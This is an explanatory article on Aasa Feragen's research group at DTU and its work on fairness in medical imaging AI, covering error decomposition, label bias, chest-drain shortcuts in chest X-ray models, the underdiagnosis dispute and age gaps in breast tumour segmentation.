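# Aasa Feragen's research on fairness in medical imaging AI

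## What does Aasa Feragen's group ask about unequal medical AI?

Aasa Feragen is a professor at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) who works on machine learning for medical images. A typical model in this field takes an X-ray or a scan and estimates, for instance, the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Such a model can be more accurate for men than for women, or for older patients than for younger ones. Feragen's group studies what causes these differences and whether anyone can remove them without making the model worse for other patients.

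Feragen trained as a pure mathematician, with a doctorate in topology from the University of Helsinki. In January 2023, Feragen gave an inaugural lecture as professor of medical image analysis. In a summary published by DTU Compute (2023), DTU's department of applied mathematics and computer science, Feragen tells technical colleagues that they are wrong to leave the debate about AI in society to politicians, activists and social scientists. *Aasa Feragen*, a profile from the later research project TRUSTMIND, lists Feragen's main interests as uncertainty in AI models, explainable AI and algorithmic fairness.

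### The project and its people

The fairness work grew out of a grant of 2.6 million kroner from the Independent Research Fund Denmark. Feragen received the grant with the neuroimaging researcher Melanie Ganz as partner, according to the Neurobiology Research Unit's *Bias and fairness in medicine*. Ganz is based in that unit, at the Copenhagen hospital Rigshospitalet. The philosopher Sune Holm, of the University of Copenhagen, and Eike Petersen, then a postdoctoral researcher at DTU, joined them. Petersen is the first author of most of the project's papers.

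The project started in April 2020 from a doubt about existing "fair" algorithms. Researchers had built these for settings such as hiring, where discrimination is illegal, by adding hard constraints to the training. According to the project's home page, DTU Compute's *Bias and fairness in medicine*, medicine needs a different definition of fairness. Few people would accept worse diagnosis for one group merely because doctors cannot diagnose another equally well.

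The group's first case was depression, which it studied using health records rather than images. It trained an algorithm on the records of six million Danes, about 200,000 of whom had a depression diagnosis. The algorithm's ability to identify depression risk varied by up to 15% between groups of people, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The blind use of AI in healthcare can lead to invisible discrimination* (2023).

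The collaboration has continued beyond the grant. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Responsibly Uncertain* describes an award of almost 11 million kroner to Feragen to study how fairness and explanation methods fail. Ganz leads a 20-million-kroner project on AI in mental health, with Feragen and Holm among the partners, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Danish researchers develop algorithms for mental health*.

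Feragen also helps run FAIMI (Fairness of AI in Medical Imaging), an academic initiative that holds workshops and tutorials. FAIMI's *Special Interest Group on Fairness of AI in Medical Imaging* (2024) lists Feragen, Ganz and Petersen as board members. According to DTU Compute's *Activities* page, the Danish project co-organised a virtual workshop in October 2022 and another a year later at MICCAI, a large conference on medical image computing.

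The group has addressed the Danish public too. DTU Compute's press list includes a June 2020 piece in the newspaper *Politiken* whose headline translates as "Algorithms copy doctors' prejudices about race and sex". In December 2022, Feragen went on the radio station P3 for an item on whether Google Translate is sexist. On 1 February 2023, Feragen, Ganz and Holm published an open letter in *Politiken*. In the headline, they ask a minister to imagine a future in which the minister becomes ill from stress.

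### The chest X-ray result that set the problem

Researchers in this field usually measure a model's accuracy by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A performance gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups of patients on a given measure. For example, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women has a gap of 0.05.

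The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that halved every woman's risk score would keep the same AUROC among women, but a doctor who acted on the scores would treat too few of them. However, the AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. Any model can detect more sick patients if its users accept more false alarms, so Feragen's group does not use the detection and false-alarm rates when it compares overall accuracy.

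An obvious possible cause of a gap is under-representation, where a group has a smaller share of the training data than other groups. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. From a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions, they built training sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images came from women, and trained neural networks on them. All the training sets were the same size, and the male and female sets contained equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits, then checked their results with two other network designs and a second X-ray collection.

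Models trained on one sex did worse on the other, and when a sex supplied only a quarter of the images, average accuracy for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But models trained on a balanced set were about as accurate for each sex as models trained on that sex alone. Because the total number of images was fixed, the balanced set had half as many images of women as the all-female set, so the models must have learned much of what they needed to assess women from the images of men.

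In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023), Petersen, Holm, Ganz and Feragen also point out that, in the same data, models trained *only* on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural thickening (scarring of the lung's lining). No disease clearly showed the reverse.

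The gap remains even when the training data contain only women, so a shortage of women in the data cannot explain it. The cause is less clear. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue may obscure part of the chest and make women's X-rays harder to read, an idea the group later tested in a separate experiment. But software produced the labels in the main collection from radiologists' written reports, and errors in those labels could also produce a gap.

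### Three sources of error

The 2023 paper reports no new experiment. Its contribution is a way of sorting explanations, which Petersen and colleagues adapted from Chen, Johansson and Sontag's *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of patients. The predictions for any one patient will vary a little from run to run. For each group of patients, the average squared difference between prediction and truth then splits into three parts:

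E[(Ŷ − Y)²] = E[(Ȳ − Y\*)²] + E[(Ŷ − Ȳ)²] + E[(Y\* − Y)²]

Here Y is the truth (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), Ŷ is the prediction from one training run, Ȳ is the average prediction over the runs, and Y\* is the best possible prediction from the image and the patient's group. E is the average over patients in the group and over training runs.

The first part is the square of the estimator bias, which is the distance between the model's average prediction across training samples and the best possible prediction. "Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. The second part, estimator variance, measures how much the predictions vary from one training sample to the next. The third is irreducible error, which even the best possible model would make because the image does not contain enough information to determine the answer. If 30% of patients whose X-rays look a certain way are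 sick, the best forecast for each of them is 0.3. Its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, no matter how many X-rays the model has seen.

Under-representation can change only the first two parts, because only they contain the model's predictions. Adding or removing training images doesn't change Y\* or Y.

The harm from under-representation depends on the groups and the model. Training minimises average error across the dataset, so the majority has the most influence. If the signs of disease differ between groups and the model is too simple to learn two rules, it will learn the majority's rule, and estimator bias will rise for the minority. A very flexible model can learn both rules, but it has only a few examples of the minority's, so variance rises instead. If one rule works for every group, under-representation may not harm a small group.

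Irreducible error can also differ between groups. Ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be of lower quality. Hormone levels affect many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so a model without hormone measurements lacks information that matters more for diagnosing women than men. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once.

An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. In both cases below, the model's error is 0.13 for group A and 0.18 for group B.

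| | Squared estimator bias | Estimator variance | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Group B, first case | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Group B, second case | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

An auditor who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart. In the first, B's images are as informative as A's, but the model has learned B badly. More images from B, perhaps with a better choice of model, could lower B's error to A's 0.13. In the second, the model has already learned B as well as it has learned A. Unlimited data of the same kind would lower B's error only to 0.15, which is still above A's present error. Unlimited data for both groups would lower A's error to 0.10 and B's to 0.15, leaving the gap unchanged.

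Chen, Johansson and Sontag proved more generally that when irreducible error differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without extra information, added bias or added variance. To equalise the errors in the second case with the same images and model, a developer has to raise A's error from 0.13 to 0.18, which does not benefit B's patients.

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the model worse for the group it served better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell's *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates it with an imaginary cancer-risk system that works less well for Black patients than for white ones. The developers first adjust the system to find more of the Black patients at risk, accepting more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, they can narrow the remaining gap only by missing more of the white patients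 at risk. Petersen and colleagues consider levelling down especially undesirable in health care, and they rule out many popular fairness methods because of it. Ferrante and Echeveste, in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), agree that algorithmic fixes will not always work where task difficulty differs strongly between groups, and they describe levelling down as an unsolved problem. Their view is not fully independent, since Ferrante sits on FAIMI's board and has written with Feragen's group.

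### When the recorded diagnoses are wrong

All of this assumes that each patient's true diagnosis is known, but developers train and test models on recorded diagnoses, some of which are wrong.

Random mistakes in the records obscure the link between image and diagnosis, so the model needs more data to learn the same rule. They also make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90% of patients in each of two groups, but a random 10% of the second group's records are wrong while the first group's are perfect. In the second group, the model agrees with the record when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so its measured accuracy is 82%. The test shows an eight-point gap even though the model is equally accurate for both groups. This is a concern for chest X-rays. Petersen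 and colleagues cite work that found high rates of label error in standard collections, with the highest rates for the oldest patients.

Label bias, a systematic error in recorded diagnoses that is worse for some groups than for others, is more dangerous. If doctors tend to overlook a disease in women when the signs are faint, a model trained on their records will learn to classify women with faint signs as healthy, and those errors will count as correct on a test set labelled by the same doctors. The results may then show no gap between men and women, even though women go undiagnosed. The best-known case that Petersen and colleagues cite is a commercial algorithm that used past health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Racial groups differed in their access to care, so the algorithm wrongly treated lower spending as a sign of better health.

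Equal scores on a test set are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance. Fairness constraints can even do harm, because they push the model towards equality on the faulty records. Ganz warns in *Measuring the reliability of trustworthy healthcare AI for mental health risk prediction*, a project Feragen leads, that enforcing fairness can increase bias where doctors systematically under-diagnose some groups. This risk is especially high in mental health, because a diagnosis depends on who seeks help and how openly they describe their symptoms.

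### More data, and better data

The practical advice in the 2023 paper follows from this analysis. Developers should first find out whether a gap is real by asking medical experts how the diagnoses were made, comparing the diagnoses with other health outcomes, or paying for more reliable labels on part of the data. They should also check finer subgroups. If a model does badly on elderly patients, and a larger share of the women than of the men in the test set are elderly, a comparison by sex will make an age problem look like a problem with women.

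The next question is what causes the gap. One test is to add patients from the worse-served group to the training data in steps and measure the error. If the error keeps falling, more data will help. If it levels off early, well above the other group's, that suggests the task is harder for these patients. Other methods try to estimate directly how much of a model's uncertainty comes from limited training and how much from the images. Petersen and colleagues don't guarantee that any of these methods will work, and all of them depend on correct labels. Nina Weng is blunter about the wider field in the summary of her DTU doctoral thesis, *Bias Reasoning and Mitigation in Medical Imaging via Generative and Interpretable Methods*, where she writes that researchers "have been trying to fix bias without first understanding it".

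The remedy depends on the answer. If the error comes from high variance, developers can include more patients from the group or use a less flexible model. If the model is too simple to fit both groups, they can make it more flexible. Where the same image implies different risks in different groups, they can train separate models or record more information about each patient. If the task is harder for one group, they need another kind of measurement, such as a blood test or a different scan, which engineers cannot choose without doctors. "Irreducible" error is irreducible only for a given input, so Petersen and colleagues argue that near-equal performance without levelling down is often achievable in theory, though they admit this may require changes to clinical practice.

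The only success they cite under this last heading is a dermatology study that greatly reduced performance differences between skin colours by further training existing models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. It fits poorly there, because a biopsy corrects the label without making the photograph more informative. By the paper's own equation, the improvement therefore came from lower estimator bias or variance. The study is good evidence for better labels, but it offers little evidence on whether new measurements can help a group whose images are harder to read.

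Petersen and colleagues' most practical recommendation for people who build datasets is still to collect diverse and representative data. Some methods automatically choose which group to sample next, but hospitals would find them hard to use.

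## Why do imaging models perform differently for men and women?

An early study of brain scans by Feragen's group suggests that under-representation does not fully explain the difference in performance between men and women. If it did, having more women in the training data would help women, perhaps at some cost to men, but the group found a different pattern.

### More women in the training data

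In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Both used MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research database. The simpler model, a logistic regression, estimated the risk from a weighted sum of four numbers: the patient's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, two regions involved in memory. The other, a neural network, received the whole three-dimensional scan and learned which features to use.

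Each training set, including the part reserved for tuning, held 379 people. In every set, 34.1% had Alzheimer's, while the share of women varied between sets from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Petersen and colleagues first tested the models on balanced sets of 100 people who either had Alzheimer's or were healthy. They also tested them on 514 people with mild cognitive impairment, which means memory or thinking problems that fall short of dementia. In this second test, the models had to predict who would develop Alzheimer's within five years, although the training sets included no one with this condition.

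The logistic regression was more accurate on average, and changing the share of women had no significant effect on it. The network tended to improve for both sexes as the share of women rose, but only three of these trends were statistically significant. These were the AUROC for men and the accuracy for men and for women, all in the test on mild cognitive impairment. No trend was significant on the task the networks were trained for. The evidence is also weaker than the p-values (about 0.005 to 0.02) suggest, because the calculation treats the 50 trained networks as independent, although many shared training patients and all made predictions for the same 514 people.

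Petersen and colleagues suggest that women's scans may be more useful for training. Women may decline more than men at the same level of brain damage, so doctors may diagnose them earlier, when the signs on a scan are fainter. A network trained on faint signs might do better on people with mild impairment, who are also at an early stage of disease. Petersen and colleagues did not test this. They think it may also explain why the models generally did better on women, although fainter signs should make women's scans harder to classify.

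Age could be part of the answer. Among people who had Alzheimer's or were about to develop it, the women averaged 72.0 years and the men 75.7, so adding women to the training set probably made its patients younger as well. When Petersen and colleagues repeated the experiment with people split at the median age of 73, more young people in the training data meant better results for young people. Two of these trends were significant and large enough to matter. Going from no younger people to only younger people raised the regression's accuracy for younger people by about 7 points on the Alzheimer's task, and the network's by about 8 points on mild cognitive impairment. Results for older people tended to get worse, though mostly not significantly. This is the pattern expected from under-representation. The regression, which the sex mix had not affected, was therefore sensitive to the age mix.

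Networks are affected more strongly when sex and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) deliberately built this correlation into training sets of ADNI scans. Most Alzheimer's patients in these sets were of one sex and most healthy subjects were of the other, while the test sets had the reverse mix. Networks trained on these sets performed much worse than networks trained on proportionate data. They had come to rely on sex as a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the disease in the data but is not a sign of it. Because the researchers created the correlation, the result shows that such a shortcut is possible but not how often it arises.

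Training a model on only one sex does not always distort the sex differences it measures. In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025) trained models to outline the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, using scans from people of a single sex and race. An expert's manual outlines showed a sex difference in the structure's volume, and the models' outlines preserved it. The manual outlines also showed a race difference, which disappeared in all but one model.

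### Does breast tissue hide the lungs?

For chest X-rays, the group suspected that breast tissue contributed to the gap, as Ganz, Holm and Feragen had suggested in a 2021 workshop paper. Breast tissue absorbs some of the X-rays and leaves the lung behind it underexposed. If this were the main cause, irreducible error would be higher for women's images.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the idea on two public datasets, the NIH one that Larrazabal and colleagues had used and CheXpert from Stanford Hospital. Some patients have a single X-ray and others have up to 184, so a few very sick people can dominate the training. The software that turns radiologists' reports into labels may also record "no finding" when a report reads "no change from previous", even if the previous image showed disease. Weng and colleagues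 therefore began by keeping only one image per patient, choosing one that showed disease if it existed.

For each disease, Feragen and her colleagues trained separate networks on sets with 0, 50 or 100% women, repeated this on ten random splits of the data, and tested on equal numbers of men and women. The clearest result was for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. On the NIH dataset, the networks did better on men whatever the share of women in training, but on CheXpert they did better on women, even though breast tissue should put women at a disadvantage in both datasets.

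Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained networks to detect pneumothorax on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of which collection was used for training. This suggests that the cause lies more in the NIH images or their labels than in what the networks had learned.

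The cropping experiment is good evidence against the claim about breast shadows, because removing the shadows should have narrowed the gap if they caused most of it. But the crop also removes the lower lungs, where some signs of disease appear, so it changes the task for everyone. Other physical differences, such as body size, are still present in the upper part of the image. The reversal between the collections shows that something about the datasets can outweigh any effect of anatomy. Anatomy could still put women at a disadvantage in both collections, even if dataset differences hide this in one.

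Weng and colleagues state their conclusion more confidently in the abstract than in the discussion, and their experiments support the more cautious version. In the abstract, they conclude that dataset-specific factors, "not fundamental physiological differences", are the main drivers of the gaps. In the discussion, they write that biological differences "may not be the main driver" and that they have tentatively rejected the earlier hypotheses.

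Networks scored considerably higher under the sampling rule than when Weng and colleagues picked each patient's image at random. They interpret this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. That is plausible, but the rule also changes who counts as healthy. A patient whose collapsed lung has healed now contributes the earlier, diseased image, so the comparison group consists of people who never had a recorded pneumothorax. Networks may score higher because this contrast is easier to learn. The rule may also discard important images, in which the lung has recovered but the treatment is still visible.

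### Chest drains as a shortcut

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The tube shows up on the X-ray, so a network can score well by detecting drains, but this is useless for finding undiagnosed patients. Before the group studied this problem, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found that a network trained on NIH reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains but only 0.770 on images without them, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026).

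*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), which Feragen and Petersen co-wrote, connected this shortcut to the performance gap between men and women. The team used a slice discovery method, which searches for sets of similar images ("slices") on which a model does unusually badly, so nobody has to guess in advance what the images have in common.

The method starts from the network's representation of each image, the list of numbers it computes before making a prediction. Olesen and colleagues added a layer that compresses this list to 128 numbers, and trained it on the same diagnosis so that it would keep the relevant information. They then grouped images with similar numbers into clusters, separately for sick and healthy patients, and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded diagnosis. To avoid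 choosing a cluster by luck, they resampled each one many times and accounted for the uncertainty in its score when ranking. A person still has to inspect the best and worst clusters and work out what distinguishes them.

Olesen and colleagues report that drains were more common than average in the worst clusters of patients with pneumothorax, and rarer than average in the worst clusters of patients without it. If the network was treating drains as a sign of disease, both results should have been the opposite.

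Their direct comparison of images with and without drains, however, fits the expected pattern, as the network had worse Brier scores on sick patients without a drain and on healthy patients with one. The description of the clusters may therefore contain an error. The network also gave images with drains a higher probability of pneumothorax in both collections, for both sexes, whether or not the patient had the disease.

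Drains were not equally common in men and women. Olesen and colleagues reused drain labels that earlier researchers had collected, for 3,543 NIH images and 972 CheXpert images:

| Share of images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

Such differences can produce a performance gap. Suppose a model scored each image only by whether it contains a drain. Its AUROC would be 0.5 plus half the difference between the drain rates of sick and healthy patients. On CheXpert, that gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because drains in healthy men cause more false alarms. On NIH, if healthy men and women had drains equally often, its AUROC would be about 0.03 higher for men, because a larger share of sick men have drains. Relying on drains would therefore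 produce the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. It doesn't obviously explain why the gap was larger on NIH, and nobody can check this with the existing labels, because NIH images without pneumothorax aren't labeled for drains.

On CheXpert, Olesen and colleagues did test the drain shortcut directly. The networks' AUROC differed significantly between men and women when drains were distributed as in the original data (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). They conclude that the shortcut explains most of the gap. This is the group's best-supported explanation for any sex gap in chest X-rays, but a non-significant difference may still be real. The best and worst clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had, which the researchers did not investigate further, and non-experts supplied some of the drain labels.

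Olesen and colleagues used the same method to identify a possible shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. They inspected 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters for ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The network apparently treated cables as a sign of disease. But the researchers did not report how often men and women had cables, or repeat the balancing test, so the link between cables and a sex gap for atelectasis is still a hypothesis.

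A model can rely on drains without performing very differently for men and women. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined models that learn by matching images with text. All of them detected pneumothorax better on images with drains, yet their results were fairly balanced between the sexes and varied more by age. Equal results would not make such a model safe. If drains are as common in women as in men, the gap may close while the model misses the disease equally often in men and women without drains. The remedy is to weaken the shortcut itself. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) selected one CheXpert image per patient, prioritizing diseased images and images that break the link between drain and disease.

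### The dispute over underdiagnosis

A separate dispute concerns the mistakes that models make once someone sets a cut-off. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR (from Boston), and all three combined (707,626 images). They measured how often the networks wrongly labelled sick patients "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Women were also underdiagnosed more often than men in CheXpert and the combined data, but men were underdiagnosed more often in NIH.

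Groups in which the networks missed more disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have increased both kinds of mistake. They concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, perhaps by amplifying the habits of the doctors whose reports supplied the labels.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not establish this. Their first objection was that it used the same cut-off for everyone. Depending on race, 7 to 9% of CheXpert images of women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 14 to 21% for women under 40. If a network gives higher "no finding" scores to a healthier group, a shared cut-off will classify more of that group as healthy, including some who are sick. The network will then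 miss more disease in that group and raise fewer false alarms, even if it reads every group's images equally well.

Their other objection is that label bias would affect the test labels as much as the training labels, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random. A network that corrected the doctors' mistakes would then look biased. The measured gaps are reliable only if the test labels are right, but in that case the training labels are right too and cannot have taught the network to underdiagnose. The labels are also noisy. On a sample that radiologists had checked, the software's "no finding" label had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of only 0.76 out of 1. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a related criticism in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari's team answered both criticisms.

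Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the networks are fair, and the original paper contains a partial defence, which is that a sick patient sent home suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased network or a badly chosen cut-off. Separate cut-offs for each group also have drawbacks, since the hospital must know every patient's group and small groups provide too little data to set one reliably. The critics' point matters most for the remedy, because a hospital can move a cut-off without retraining the network, but correcting wrong labels requires someone to diagnose the images again.

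Later work mostly supports the critics on the role of the cut-off. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled the test sets of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to even out differences in race, age and disease frequency, which removed part of the gaps in error rates. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared 117 models built on nine image-processing networks. They found no significant sex difference in AUROC within NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR or the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR. At a shared cut-off, however, the false-alarm rate differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of the 117 models on MIMIC-CXR and 55 on CheXpert. The sex with fewer false alarms usually had more missed disease.

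Lotfinia and colleagues also found that researchers can overstate the evidence for a difference by counting several X-rays of one patient as independent. When the team shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference was due to chance, a test that treated every image as independent still gave a "significant" difference in false alarms about half the time. After the team corrected for this in published chest X-ray studies, 16 of 21 differences in error rates remained significant, so most of the reported gaps are probably real, whatever causes them.

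It is less clear whether models also rank women's images less well than men's. On the official NIH test set, *CLARiTy* (2025) reports average AUROCs that differ by only 0.001 to 0.003 between the sexes. But the model in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did better on men in every collection tested. On CheXpert, for example, its AUROC was 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant average difference, though their test would typically have missed one below about 0.035. They did find an exception in the Spanish collection PadChest, where seven of nine models were significantly better at detecting an enlarged heart in women. An average over many diseases, like the one in *CLARiTy*, can hide such exceptions. Weng and colleagues had already found that models did better on men for some diseases and on women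 for others.

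## Why are breast tumours outlined less accurately in younger women, and does ethnicity matter?

In late 2025, Feragen's group published two studies of segmentation, the task of marking which parts of an image belong to a structure such as a tumour. Doctors use these outlines to measure a tumour and see whether treatment is shrinking it. Both studies found that neural networks outline breast tumours less accurately in younger women than in older ones. A shortage of young women in the training data does not explain this. The group argues that young women's tumours are inherently harder to outline, which is possible, but the experiments don't establish it. The evidence on ethnicity is weaker, mainly because some of the ethnic groups are very small.

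### Two outlines of every tumour

Both studies use MAMA-MIA, a public collection of MRI scans from 1,506 women with breast cancer, all taken before chemotherapy. The women came from four American cohorts: I-SPY 2 (980 women), Duke (291), I-SPY 1 (171) and NACT (64). The scans vary a good deal. According to *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation*, NACT scans average 60 slices and Duke scans average 169.

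Each tumour has one outline from a neural network and one from a human expert, which serves as the reference. Experts had already outlined 411 of the tumours for earlier studies, and a panel of 16 experts corrected the network's outlines for the other 1,095 (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations*).

The two outlines are therefore less independent than they seem, because they match wherever an expert left the network's outline unchanged. The network had also trained on 251 Duke scans with expert outlines, apparently the same 251 that are in the collection. It worked inside a box around the tumour, so it didn't have to search the whole breast. All three facts make the machine outlines seem more accurate than they would be on new patients.

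The usual measure of agreement is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 |P ∩ Q| / (|P| + |Q|)

Here P is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside the model's outline, Q is the set inside the reference outline, and the bars give the number of voxels in a set. If each outline contains 100 voxels and they share 80, the Dice score is 0.8. The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

The studies also use HD95, which measures how far apart the edges of two outlines are. It is the distance within which 95% of the points on one outline's surface have a nearest point on the other, so a lower value means the outlines match more closely.

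### The age gap

In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) compared the machine outlines with the expert ones in three age groups. The mean Dice score was 0.808 for women up to about 40, 0.820 for women between 40 and 55, and 0.861 for women over 55. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores between patients.

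The audit also counted how many women in each group had a Dice score in the top quarter of all cases. Young women did so 0.699 times as often as older women, a difference of 8.9 percentage points, which works out at about 21% of the young women and 29% of the older women.

The gap remained after Parikh and colleagues adjusted for cohort, and they call it "intrinsic". This was a weak test, because about a fifth of the women in every cohort were under 40, so the mix of cohorts could hardly have produced an age gap. The size of the age effect also differed strongly between cohorts (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which fits badly with a purely biological cause and suggests that scanners, patient selection or the outlines themselves contribute.

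To test for under-representation, they trained a new network on 349 women from each age group, using only the expert outlines. The young women scored 0.730, the middle group 0.733 and the older women 0.770. A gap of 0.040 between the young and older women remained (p = 0.026).

The balanced experiment shows that a gap can exist even without a shortage of young women in the training data. It doesn't show that balancing the ages reduced the gap from 0.053 to 0.040, because the original network had trained on 331 other outlines, not on MAMA-MIA's mix of ages, and had the advantages described above.

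In both sets of results, the middle group is much closer to the young women than to the older ones. The networks do better on women over 55 than on the other patients, who make up almost three quarters of the total, but they do not improve steadily with each decade of age.

### The biased ruler

A month later, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) followed up with *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, which examines how label bias in the reference outlines affects such an audit. They used the machine outlines as a realistic example of flawed references, since many datasets rely on outlines drawn at least partly by software. They trained all the networks below on data from 349 women per age group.

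| Training | Reference used for scoring | Young | Middle | Older | Gap, older minus young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert outlines | Machine | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Good cases of young women swapped to machine outlines | Expert | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Good cases of older women swapped to machine outlines | Expert | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
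| Equal shares of easy and hard cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Machine outlines throughout | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows compare the same network's predictions with different references, and changing the reference widens the gap by 40%. The machine outlines are worse for young women, so a network that outlines a young woman's tumour correctly is penalised more for disagreeing with them. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. It is the most secure result in the follow-up because the network was not retrained, so chance differences between training runs cannot have caused it.

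They warn that scoring a model against biased outlines (a "biased ruler") could hide its failures, although in their experiment it exaggerated them. Failures are most likely to stay hidden when developers train and test a model on the same flawed outlines, as also happens with faulty diagnoses. The follow-up includes a network trained on machine outlines but reports its scores only against expert ones, so it doesn't test this case.

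That network, shown in the last row, has a gap of 0.066, which is 66% larger than the gap after training on expert outlines. Scores fell for every group, but they fell by 0.051 for young women and only 0.025 for older women. Developers increasingly train new models on outlines produced by earlier ones, so if one model outlines young women's tumours poorly, the next may do so even more poorly.

### How firm are the follow-up results?

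The swap experiments are harder to interpret than Parikh and colleagues suggest. Replacing the good outlines of older women with machine outlines widened the gap to 0.057, yet they describe the gap as stable. That increase is about as large as the biased ruler effect, which they treat as critical. The gap widened because older women's scores rose, which is odd given that their training outlines had supposedly become worse.

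Chance is a likely reason. The scores vary so much between patients that the baseline gap of 0.040 has a standard error of about 0.016, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.07. Changes between experiments may be more precise, because the networks share many patients, but the follow-up does not test whether any of the changes is significant. Since swapping labels can move the gap by 0.017 for no clear reason, the experiment that found an increase of 0.026 after training on machine outlines needs repeating with several training runs before anyone relies on the size of that increase.

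The swaps also changed the outlines too little to rule out label bias. The researchers swapped outlines only in cases where two radiologists had rated the machine's version "Good" and it closely matched the expert's. A fair test would have replaced the poor outlines, where the two versions differ. The follow-up did not test whether the expert outlines are themselves worse for young women, which is quite possible when experts are correcting a machine's work.

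The test of hard cases has a similar weakness. Giving every age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases only reduced the gap to 0.036, which suggests that more difficult tumours don't fully explain the lower accuracy in young women. However, the sorting relied partly on the radiologists' ratings, and Garrucho and colleagues report that the two raters often disagreed (their kappa was 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). "Hard" is also a broad category, so young women's hard cases may be harder than older women's.

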